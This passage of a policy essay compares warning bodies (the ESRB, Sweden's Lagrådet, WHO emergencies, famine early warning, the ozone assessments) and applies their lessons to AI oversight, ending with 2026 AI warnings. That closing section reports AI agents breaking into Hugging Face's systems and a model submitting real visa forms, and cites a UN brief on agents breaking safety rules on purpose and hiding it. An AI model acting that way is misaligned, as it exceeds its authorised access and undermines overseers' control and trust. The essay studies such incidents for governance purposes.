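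The ESRB's work on housing is the nearest thing to a comparison between warnings that require a reply and warnings that do not. In 2016 it warned eight countries that housing risks, such as heavy household debt, could endanger their financial systems. By 2019 it judged that six of them still needed to do more, and sent them recommendations. It also sent first warnings to five other countries. In February 2022 it published a new assessment of all 11, which Unassuming Economist (2022) relays:

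| Received in 2019 | Housing risk still high in 2022 | Housing risk rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, with a duty to reply | Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | Belgium, Finland |
| Warning, with no duty to reply | Norway | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland |

Risk was still high in four of the six countries that had to reply, compared with one of the five that received only a warning. But the ESRB had issued recommendations only to countries where an earlier warning had not been enough, so these were probably harder cases from the start. House prices also rose in much of Europe during the pandemic, whatever the authorities did. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the duty to reply helped or backfired.

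The ESRB recommended that Luxembourg create a legal power to limit mortgage lending, then use it, and make broader changes to the housing market. The government had already proposed a law, but parliament had not adopted it, Delano reported at the time. Parliament passed it that December, and lending limits took effect in January 2021. Luxembourg therefore did much of what the ESRB asked, but its housing risk was still high a year later. The ESRB may have sped up the bill's passage, but the idea did not come from its recommendation, since the bill came first.

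The Netherlands required banks to hold more capital against mortgages from 2022, but still let buyers borrow the full value of a home. France received only a warning, yet its authorities told banks in December 2019 to limit the length of mortgages and the share of income spent on repayments. They made those limits binding in 2022. Germany also received only a warning in 2019, and the ESRB sent it a recommendation in 2022.

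Three years after the 2016 warnings, six of the eight countries warned had not done enough. A public warning with no duty to reply was therefore often too weak, even from a board that included the countries' own central bankers. It is still unclear whether adding the duty made much difference.

The process would also be far too slow for AI. Addressees of the 2019 recommendations had to send their first replies by the end of October 2020, and the ESRB was still grading later replies four years after it made the recommendations (ESRB, 2023). It published its first assessment of the German and Austrian replies in July 2024, more than two years after making recommendations to those countries.

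### Sweden's Lagrådet

Lagrådet, the Council on Legislation, reviews draft bills before the Swedish government submits them to parliament. Its divisions have three members, including at least one judge from each of the country's two supreme courts, according to Lagrådet's *Council on Legislation*. They check whether a bill fits the constitution and other laws, whether it will achieve its stated purpose, and what problems it may cause in practice. They cannot block the bill. The government can skip the review if it would be pointless or cause a seriously harmful delay, but must give parliament its reasons.

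The government's drafting handbook tells officials to follow Lagrådet's advice unless they have strong reasons not to. If they reject it, they must answer the judges' arguments in the bill, in as much detail as those arguments require. Members of parliament therefore receive the objection and the reply together before they vote.

Parliament's constitutional committee, Konstitutionsutskottet, has counted how often governments took Lagrådet's advice in four parliamentary years between 2012 and 2018. According to its December 2018 report, *Granskning av statsrådens tjänsteutövning och regeringsärendenas handläggning*, Lagrådet commented on 361 bills and opposed or seriously questioned all or part of 52 of them.

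| What the government did with the advice | All 361 bills | The 52 most criticised bills |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it, at least mainly | 74% | 31% |
| Followed it in part | 20% | 21% |
| Mostly or entirely rejected it | 6% | 48% |

(For the 52 bills, the committee looked only at the parts that Lagrådet had criticised so strongly.)

Most of the advice was easy to follow. Of the bills that Lagrådet's judges commented on, about 95% received at least some technical comments, such as a note about an unclear clause or a mismatch between two sections. When the judges objected to something the government cared about, the government rejected their advice entirely in almost half the cases. It nearly always gave reasons, but the committee found that the government claimed in the introductions to some bills to have largely followed Lagrådet's advice when it had departed from it on important points.

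Konstitutionsutskottet repeated the exercise in December 2025 for four later parliamentary years. Lagrådet had opposed or seriously questioned 37 bills in that period, and the government had followed its advice on just under half of them. The government also took less of Lagrådet's advice overall in the two most recent years.

The 2018 count understates Lagrådet's influence because it leaves out bills that the government abandoned after the review. For *Lagrådet* (2023), written for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, an employers' group, Östlund read all 2,002 opinions that the council issued from October 2006 to October 2022. He examined 33 business-related cases in which the judges had rejected all or part of a proposal. The government dealt with the criticism at least partly in 22 cases and ignored it in seven. Parliament passed five of those seven proposals.

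Some of Östlund's cases show what the advice can achieve. In 2014 a new government tried to end a rule requiring regions to let patients choose between competing primary care providers. It did not consult Lagrådet, but a parliamentary committee did. The judges found that the government had prepared the bill so poorly that it broke a constitutional requirement, and the government withdrew it within a month of presenting it. In 2018 a later government went ahead with a bill to limit profits in publicly funded welfare, despite severe criticism, and parliament voted it down.

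In another case, Lagrådet, a council of judges that can only advise, opposed a plan to make broadcasters disclose their owners, partly because nothing would happen to a broadcaster that refused. The government added supervision and penalties, and Lagrådet then had no objection.

Sundström's *Försvaret av lagen* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites a report by political scientists studying the Swedish parliament, SNS's *Demokratirådets rapport 2026. Huset på Helgeandsholmen* (2026), which found that about 90% of a bill's text stays the same after Lagrådet's review, even when the criticism was severe. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government can fix a constitutional fault by deleting one sentence. Sundström accepts that it does not show what the changed 10% contains.

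Sundström's figures on the quality of bills are more worrying. Lagrådet severely criticised 3.5% of the drafts it received between 2006 and 2022, but 7.6% under the government that took office in 2022. The judges may have become stricter, but it seems at least as likely that the government cared less about their disapproval. Sundström notes that even opposition parties often vote for bills that Lagrådet has criticised.

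Lagrådet's influence comes from the courts as well as from its right to be answered, because Swedish courts must refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution. In 2019 the justice minister, Morgan Johansson, withdrew a plan to ban participation in terrorist organisations after Lagrådet found that it violated freedom of association, explaining that courts would not convict people under such a law. Courts have seldom used this power, but Lagrådet's warning to Johansson was effectively a forecast of what judges would do. In most countries, an AI company that rejects an expert panel's advice does not face a similar check from the courts.

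### What an acceptance rate can hide

All four bodies have respectable numbers, but a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of how much they changed. Suppose a body makes 80 easy recommendations and 20 hard ones, and addressees accept 72 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones, a rate of 76%. The next year it makes 80 easy recommendations and 10 hard ones, and addressees accept 72 and 2, which raises the rate to 82%. If addressees would have made 60 of the 72 easy changes anyway in each year, the body brought about 16 changes in the first year and 14 in the second.

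The ESRB has come close to acknowledging this problem. In a separate report from July 2021, it found high compliance with two recommendations on monitoring housing risk, and explained that most national authorities already had a system for monitoring it. The recommendations can therefore have caused little of the compliance.

An AI oversight body could make its figures less misleading by recording, before a company replies to a request, whether the company already planned the change, roughly how much it would cost, and how anyone would know it had worked. The body could then report results for cheap and expensive requests separately, as the Swedish committee in effect did when it singled out the 52 most criticised bills. A later check on whether the company had kept its promise would matter more than the initial grade.

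### A term sheet for an AI body

Rosenbacke and colleagues set out terms for a small independent body modelled partly on Lagrådet and partly on the Trial of the Pyx, in which a jury of outsiders has tested Britain's coins for more than seven centuries. The body would ask AI laboratories, and the funds that invest in them, three questions. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

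An acceptable answer would have to name a person, give a date and a number that somebody else can measure, and describe a way of stopping the system that the organisation has used or tested. An honest statement that it has never used or tested one would also pass. The body would publish its judgement of each answer with reasons, but would not test models, issue ratings or certify anything as safe.

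Because this task is narrow, the body could judge an answer without seeing a laboratory's secrets, which would avoid most of the trouble over access and redaction that METR has had. But a laboratory could name a manager, give a date and a number, admit that it had never tested a stop, and still pass, because the test would catch vague answers but not bad arrangements that are described precisely.

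The publication terms have the best support. The body would publish each organisation's answer as received, unchanged, beside its own judgement. Swedish members of parliament get much the same pair of documents, and they have sometimes sided with the judges. The body would also keep a running list of who had answered, exposing those who had not, as the NTSB's public statuses do.

The funding terms have more mixed support. Laboratories and investors would pay a levy into a common pool, with no contributor providing more than 20%, and the body would need two years of money before it published its first judgement. The CSB's yearly struggle to survive is a good argument for money in advance, though two years is short. The four records contain no test of the 20% cap. The cap requires at least five contributors, and if there were exactly five, the loss of one would break it, because the remaining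 four would have to provide 25% each if they paid equal shares. With seven equal contributors, two could leave without breaking the cap. The cap also does not stop the laboratories from cutting the levy together.

Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. This would stop an angry funder from removing them, but the term sheet does not specify who appoints members or fills vacancies, the area where the CSB has been weakest.

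The body would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers, and update them every six months. That is far quicker than the ESRB. The NTSB's practice supports a fixed deadline, though not these particular periods. A shorter limit for urgent questions, like the NTSB's 30 days, would also be sensible. The body would need enough staff to keep to its timetable. Even Lagrådet risked being unable to review every bill in early 2026, and in December 2025 Konstitutionsutskottet (2025) was considering a proposal to give it another division.

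The most important thing missing from the term sheet is a duty for laboratories to reply. The Swedish government has to submit most of its important bills to Lagrådet and deal with its objections before parliament votes. Laboratories would not have to answer the proposed body, which would judge their general arrangements instead of a particular decision they were about to make. A closer copy of Lagrådet would review a company's case for releasing a model, and the company would have to publish its answer to any objection before the release. A company could accept that duty by contract, but one that expected a bad opinion would have good reason not to sign, so a law would work better.

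The closure clause, which would dissolve the body if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years, has the least support. It would let the laboratories and funds close the body by staying away, and a single cooperative fund could keep it open however poor its work was. Rosenbacke and colleagues presumably want to avoid an institution that survives without a purpose, which is reasonable. It would be better to have outsiders review after two years whether anyone had used the body's judgements, and to treat a boycott as a finding to publish.

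## Alarms addressed to governments: epidemics, famine and the ozone layer

An international body that warns governments depends on their cooperation, even when a treaty gives it a formal role. No parliament can pass a law that makes other governments respond to a warning, as it can with a laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has one of the most elaborate warning systems of this kind.

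### How WHO declares an emergency

For epidemics, the alarm is a "public health emergency of international concern". The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, define this as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths.

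A government that finds a possible emergency on its territory must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected government and an Emergency Committee of outside experts, but does not need the agreement of either. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee opposed it.

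After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". These expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024).

The Regulations impose a duty to reply only on countries that go beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupt travel, for example by turning visitors away. These countries must tell WHO within 48 hours and give their reasons. Countries that do less than WHO advised do not have to explain themselves, which is odd in a system meant to stop epidemics, but the Regulations also aim to protect trade and travel.

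Until 2025 the alarm had only one level, so the committee had to choose between an international emergency and nothing. It declined three times to recommend declaring an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo before doing so in July 2019. After the third meeting its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said that a declaration offered little to gain and potentially a lot to lose. The experts evidently considered the effects of a declaration, although these are not part of the legal definition of an emergency.

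### Influenza in 2009

WHO declared its first emergency on 25 April 2009, over a new strain of H1N1 influenza in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June Margaret Chan, then Director-General, announced a pandemic, the highest level on its separate six-phase scale for influenza. The phases measured how far the virus had spread, not how ill it made people, and most patients had only mild symptoms. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated less than a tenth of its population.

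A year later, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported that scientists who helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it. WHO had not disclosed this. A BMJ editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, added that the expert who wrote the guidance on antiviral drugs was receiving payments from Roche, the maker of Tamiflu.

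WHO also kept the names of the 16 committee members secret. A spokesman said this protected them from outside pressure, according to Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* reported that a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had accused WHO of wasting public money.

An independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence of malfeasance, according to Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*. KFF reports that it also found no evidence that WHO had exaggerated the danger to help vaccine companies. But the draft report criticised WHO's secrecy, its poor handling of conflicts of interest and its "needlessly complex" definition of a pandemic (Medical Xpress, 2011).

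The virus spread around the world, though many people remember the declaration as a false alarm. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and Dawood and colleagues later estimated that between 152,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year. WHO was right about the spread but explained poorly how severe the disease might be. Cohen and Carter quote Gerd Gigerenzer, a specialist in risk communication, who complained that "uncertainty was not communicated" and that WHO's estimate of two billion likely cases had no scientific basis. A health minister deciding how much vaccine to buy needed a range of possible death rates, updated as evidence came in.

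The secrecy damaged WHO further because it could not point to an open, independent committee once the accusations began. The Regulations now require the Director-General to tell governments who sits on the committee and what it advised.

### Ebola in 2014

In 2014 WHO made the opposite mistake. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak on 23 March. Eight days later Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients, called the outbreak unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman publicly played this down. In June the charity said the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, and by then the affected countries had reported 932 deaths.

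Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. Some worried that it would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, judged the delay unjustifiable. It recommended an intermediate level of alarm, so that WHO could call for help without declaring a full emergency.

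More than 11,000 people eventually died. Kucharski and colleagues (2015) used a model to estimate that additional treatment beds in Sierra Leone, one of the three worst-affected countries, prevented about 57,000 cases, and that opening them a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500. The late declaration probably led to more deaths, because the United States and Britain announced military help in September, within weeks of it being made. But an earlier declaration would not necessarily have brought the beds a month sooner.

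### COVID-19 in January 2020

The committee was split over whether the new coronavirus outbreak was an emergency when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January, when countries outside China had confirmed fewer than 100 cases and no deaths. The declaration came six weeks before WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, and many governments made little use of that time.

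An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, later called February 2020 a lost month. It thought WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier, but it also found that many countries had preferred to wait and see. Governments moved much faster around 11 March, when WHO began using the word "pandemic", which had no legal effect under the Regulations at the time. The word may have helped, but the deaths in Italy probably influenced governments more.

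The single level of alarm may have contributed to the slow response. WHO had declared five earlier emergencies, including one over polio that was still in force after almost six years. None since 2009 had required most rich countries to do much at home, so a European minister could easily take the sixth for another distant problem. The advice was also vague about scale. WHO told every country to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts, but a government could claim to be doing this with a handful of tests and a few dozen tracers.

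### A higher alarm, but no lower one

In 2024 WHO's member states added a "pandemic emergency" above the existing alarm. A disease qualifies if it requires action across the whole of government and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The Director-General can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up. The states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the existing alarm.

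The new level would have been useful in January 2020, because ministers could have seen from it that COVID-19 was a different kind of emergency from polio. It would not have helped with Ebola in 2014, when officials were reluctant to use even the existing alarm. The Stocking panel had asked for a lower level to address that reluctance.

The amendments took effect in September 2025, but eleven countries had rejected them, including the United States. The amended text still describes WHO's recommendations as non-binding, but the US health department, HHS (2025), wrongly claimed that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns. The US rejection shows that a government may resist a stronger alarm even when the alarm carries no power to give orders.

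### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026, and WHO declared an international emergency two days later. This was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

At the time of the declaration, WHO knew of only ten laboratory-confirmed cases, eight in Congo and two in Uganda, and 80 suspected deaths in Congo. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains why that was enough for a declaration. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and the two patients in Uganda's capital had no apparent link to each other. Both facts suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola. WHO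 treated its uncertainty about the number of cases as a reason to act, which it had failed to do in 2014.

The epidemic still grew very large. By mid-August Congo had confirmed 5,021 cases, and Tedros said the outbreak "had a big head start", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). By 24 November Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

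The outbreak gained much of its head start before WHO could have made any declaration. *Uganda closes its border with Congo* (Muhumuza, 2026) reported that laboratories had tested for a more common type of Ebola and identified the right one weeks late. After the declaration, armed groups and attacks on clinics obstructed the response, and health experts also blamed earlier cuts in foreign aid. WHO's own emergency fund had released $3.9 million by 20 May, a small sum for an epidemic in a war zone.

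Uganda did much better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July and that the committee praised the country's rapid control of the disease. Both countries received the same alarm on the same day, so the difference must come largely from how far the virus had already spread and what each country could do about it.

### Whether governments follow the advice

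In its May declaration, WHO advised every other country not to close its borders or restrict travel and trade. Two days later, Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry from Congo and Uganda, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). Canada barred residents of the affected countries for 90 days, and the United States barred non-citizens who had recently been there. In July the United States also stopped its own citizens in Congo from flying home until they had spent 21 days in a third country. The European Union refused to add border measures, even after the United States asked European governments for them.

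Governments had behaved similarly in earlier emergencies. The Stocking panel found that in 2014 nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. In February 2020 Roojin Habibi and other legal scholars wrote in the Lancet that about two-thirds of the countries restricting travel over COVID-19 had not reported their restrictions to WHO, although the Regulations required them to. A duty to explain achieves little if governments face no consequences for ignoring it.

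WHO's alarms therefore change what governments do, but often not in the way WHO wants. A travel ban is quick, it reassures voters, and foreigners bear much of the burden. Paying for laboratories in another country is slower and attracts less attention at home.

WHO's advice is not always right, either. In May, WHO wrote that border closures "have no basis in science", which is too strong as a general claim. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that the travel quarantine around Wuhan cut COVID-19 cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. WHO's argument is stronger for land borders, where a closure can push people onto unmonitored paths. Uganda closed its long border with Congo on 27 May against this advice and then contained the disease. But it also traced contacts and postponed a religious festival that can draw two million people, so nobody can tell how much the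 closure helped.

Travel bans also harm the country that reported the disease. In November 2021 South Africa quickly reported a new COVID-19 variant, and within days dozens of countries stopped flights from the country. Tedros warned in May 2026 that travel bans could discourage open reporting (Anadolu Agency, 2026). AI companies have a similar reason to hide near misses.

### The famine in Somalia

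Famines usually develop more slowly than epidemics, which gives governments more time to respond. Two groups watched for famine in Somalia in 2010. One was the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985 and still funds, and the other was a UN-run food security unit. Their warnings became steadily more alarming:

- In August 2010 forecasters expected poor rains at the end of the year, because of the Pacific weather pattern known as La Niña.
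- By November the rains were failing, and analysts called for early preparations.
- In March 2011 FEWS NET warned of famine in some areas if the next rains failed too.
- In June it described the food emergency in the eastern Horn of Africa as the most severe in the world.
- On 20 July the UN declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia, and later extended the declaration to others.

Donors gave relatively little during the first eleven months, and aid rose steeply only after the UN declared a famine. Checchi and Robinson (2013) estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. More than half of the victims were children under five, and roughly half of all victims had died before the declaration.

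The delay was partly due to the definition of famine. An area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. These strict criteria protect the word's credibility by stopping governments and charities from using it whenever they want money, but they also mean that a famine can be declared only once the disaster is under way.

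Suppose 500,000 people live in an area that has just reached the famine threshold. About 100 of them die each day, compared with perhaps 25 in normal times. If analysts need four weeks to survey households, check the results and agree on a declaration, 2,100 more people than normal will have died by the time they announce it. Many others will be too weak for food to save them, and most of the food will not have arrived.

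The experts in Somalia issued early and largely correct forecasts before people died, but donors treated the formal declaration of famine as the alarm that counted. An AI oversight body could have the same problem if it published frequent notices of concern and kept one dramatic label for confirmed harm, because companies might learn to ignore everything except the label.

Donors had other reasons to hesitate. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had driven out many aid agencies. American law made it a crime to give the group material support, so agencies feared prosecution if al-Shabaab seized their food. On 2 August, 13 days after the declaration, the US government told agencies that it would not prosecute them for aid diverted despite their honest efforts to prevent it. Officials could have done this months earlier, and the declaration probably prompted them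 to act.

### What changed by 2017

Drought threatened Somalia with famine again in 2017. Analysts warned of it in January, and in February the UN appealed for money for Somalia and three other countries. Donors responded within weeks, and by mid-year aid agencies were reaching about three million Somalis a month. The UN never declared a famine in Somalia. In a later statistical study, Warsame and colleagues estimated that there were about 45,000 additional deaths in 2017 and 2018, roughly a sixth of the earlier toll.

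Better use of warnings probably explains some of the improvement, since many of the officials involved remembered 2011. But Somalia had also changed. It had an internationally recognised government, al-Shabaab held less territory, and agencies could send cash to people's mobile phones instead of moving food through a war zone. The two droughts also differed. The comparison supports early action but does not show how many lives the warnings saved.

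The UN has since tried to make donors less dependent on a dramatic declaration. In 2020 its emergency fund released $15 million for Somalia on the strength of a forecast, under a plan agreed in advance. With such a plan, donors decide which warnings justify spending before people go hungry, so they don't have to argue about it when a warning comes. This works best for precautions that are cheap compared with the harm. An AI company could similarly agree to more testing or closer monitoring once a forecast crosses a set level, but it would be much less likely to agree to withdraw its main product.

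Donors can also lose the warnings altogether. FEWS NET went offline for months in 2025 after the US government froze foreign aid. A warning body with one funder can disappear for reasons unrelated to the quality of its forecasts.

### The ozone layer

The international response to ozone loss is probably the best example of governments acting on a scientific warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before their government banned most of them in 1978.

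The US National Academy of Sciences then cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. But in May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which none of the models had predicted.

Early in 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other agencies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists. It gave negotiators a common account of the chemistry and of what would happen if CFC production kept growing. The political scientist Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, considers it a turning point because governments could no longer choose whichever national study suited them.

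In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The evidence became much stronger over the following months. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and countries have now phased out almost all production of the controlled chemicals.

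### How much the ozone warnings did

The treaty had several advantages besides good science. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Substitutes were not ready in 1987, but DuPont, the leading American producer, had indicated in 1986 that it could develop them in about five years if there was a market for them. It could then expect to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer skin cancers, would be worth more than a hundred times the costs.

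National regulation made the warnings effective. The American agency already had authority over CFCs, and an environmental group's lawsuit had led it to accept a deadline for deciding on new rules. American producers endorsed international limits in 1986, partly because they feared national rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors. Britain and France had the same scientific evidence but faced less domestic pressure to regulate, and they resisted deep cuts for most of the negotiations. This contrast suggests that the assessment alone was not enough to win support for deep cuts.

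DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs is better evidence that the science mattered. In early March 1988 its chairman told American senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop production. The Protocol had already reduced the future value of the business, but the evidence changed during those weeks while the Protocol stayed the same.

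The Protocol also has a review process that an AI warning body could copy. Its members must reassess their controls at least every four years in light of new scientific, technical and economic information. Experts on possible substitutes report alongside the atmospheric scientists, so governments learn how large a danger is and what they could do about it at the same time. Each assessment leads to a scheduled decision, for which governments must meet and consider the advice, though they can still reject it.

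Climate change shows how much the other advantages mattered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has published major assessments since 1990, drawing on far more scientists and giving decades of warning. Governments have signed treaties and made cleaner energy much cheaper, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% above their 1990 level. The panel can describe the obstacles to cutting emissions but can't remove them. Fossil fuels run most of the world economy, and a country that cuts its own emissions pays most of the cost while receiving only a small share of the benefit.

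### Comparing the cases

| Warning | Lead time | Clarity of the requested action | Cost of acting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | Months before the main northern wave | Fairly clear, but little guidance on severity | Moderate | Fast, with much unused vaccine |
| Ebola, 2014 | Almost none; 932 people had already died | Clear | High for affected countries, low for donors | Large but late; many travel bans |
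| COVID-19, January 2020 | About six weeks before WHO called it a pandemic | Vague about the scale of preparation | Low to prepare, very high to restrict daily life | Weak in many countries until deaths rose |
| Ebola, 2026 | Declared quickly, but after weeks of hidden spread | Clear | High in a war zone | Control in Uganda but not in Congo; travel bans |
| Somalia, 2010–11 | Eleven months before the famine declaration | Clear, but hard to carry out | Moderate, with legal risks for agencies | Mostly after the declaration |
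| Somalia, 2017 | A few months | Clear | Moderate | Early aid; no famine declared |
| Ozone, 1974–87 | Decades before the worst expected harm | Very clear by 1987: cut named chemicals | Low compared with the benefits | Binding treaty and a near-total phase-out |
| Climate, since 1990 | Decades | Clear goal, many possible routes | High and spread across the economy | Treaties, but higher emissions |

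The ratings of clarity and cost are rough judgements, and eight famous cases are not a fair sample. Even so, a longer lead time did not reliably bring a better response. Climate scientists gave governments decades of warning, and Somalia's forecasters gave donors more time before the 2011 famine than in 2017. A clear request was not enough either, since WHO advised very clearly against travel bans and many governments imposed them anyway.

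How much action cost and who had to pay seem to explain more. Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has only a few leading producers, which governments could identify and regulate. But DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements to the same customers. An AI company that holds back its most capable model may have nothing comparable to sell.

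## AI warnings in 2026 and what followed

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, and historians have since worked out who knew what before each decision. The AI warnings of 2026 are between a few days and five months old. They came out while AI companies were disclosing security breaches and their chief executives were calling for a slowdown, so a government or company that acted after a warning may have had other reasons.

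A warning deserves some credit if it reached the people in charge before they decided. It deserves more if their response contains something they could only have got from the warning, such as a particular figure or request.

### The UN panel's two warnings

General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 set up the UN panel. The panel's reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss AI. The reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but is not supposed to tell governments what to do about it.

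The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Yoshua Bengio added that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged leaders to act on the evidence without delay. Ministers who accepted these warnings would still have had to work out what to do. The report also covered seven broad subjects, including health, education and human rights, so ministers had much else in it to consider.

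The panel's report warned about safeguards before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which was the clearest public evidence that the panel was right. But the warning was too general to help anyone prevent the breach.

The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The panel's own timetable has the same problem. Its next annual report is for the second Dialogue in May 2027, ten months after the first. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the company will make about as much progress between the two meetings as it used to make in twenty months.

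The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can respond faster through thematic briefs. On 21 September it released an unedited version of its first, on the Hugging Face breach. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today, particularly as agents become more capable and better at hiding what they do.

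The brief gives two explanations of what went wrong. The more immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one is that current training methods may give agents goals of their own, so that they break safety rules on purpose and hide it. A company can fix a security gap in days, but changing how it trains its agents could take years and put it behind its rivals. A developer that wanted to do the minimum could therefore fix only the security gap and say, with some justification, that it had learned the lesson.

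The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It therefore avoided the kind of false reassurance that Italian officials gave in L'Aquila. The panel came closest to a request when it pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already rely on incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that even those practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

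In October, the European Commission called its special meeting on loss of control, and the White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The UN brief came early enough to have had some influence on these decisions, but officials did not need the UN panel to learn about recent incidents. OpenAI's breach had been public knowledge for more than two months, and Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had submitted real visa forms. The US government had also rejected the panel's authority from the start, so the brief is unlikely to have changed US policy.

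### A call from twenty countries

On the day of the UN brief, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission jointly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

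The last of these functions would fill a gap in the UN panel's mandate, which does not require anyone to meet when the panel publishes a brief. Governments could still choose not to act, but they would have to meet to discuss the danger. The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews work in a similar way, except that they follow a fixed schedule instead of being triggered by a measurement.

The 22 signatures include those of the German chancellor, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the prime ministers of Norway, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

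Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China. The signatories could create an institution without those two countries and convene its members at any time, but its inspectors could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing without permission. The companies themselves would then have to supply the measurements that were supposed to trigger a meeting. Countries that stay out do not always oppose the idea. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

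The September brief almost certainly did not prompt the call. Officials would have needed more than a few hours to agree on a text and collect 22 signatures from four continents and Oceania, and the text does not mention the UN panel. Some governments might have seen a draft of the brief, but there is no sign that any did. The July report came early enough to have influenced the call, and its central warning resembles a line in the call about development outpacing people's ability to manage the risks. But the signatories attributed that concern to "leading scientists and executives", and Dario Amodei had made the same argument in his essay nine days earlier. The signatories also referred to AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Most likely, the panel and the governments were both reacting to the summer's incidents.

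### Pledges in Paris and Washington

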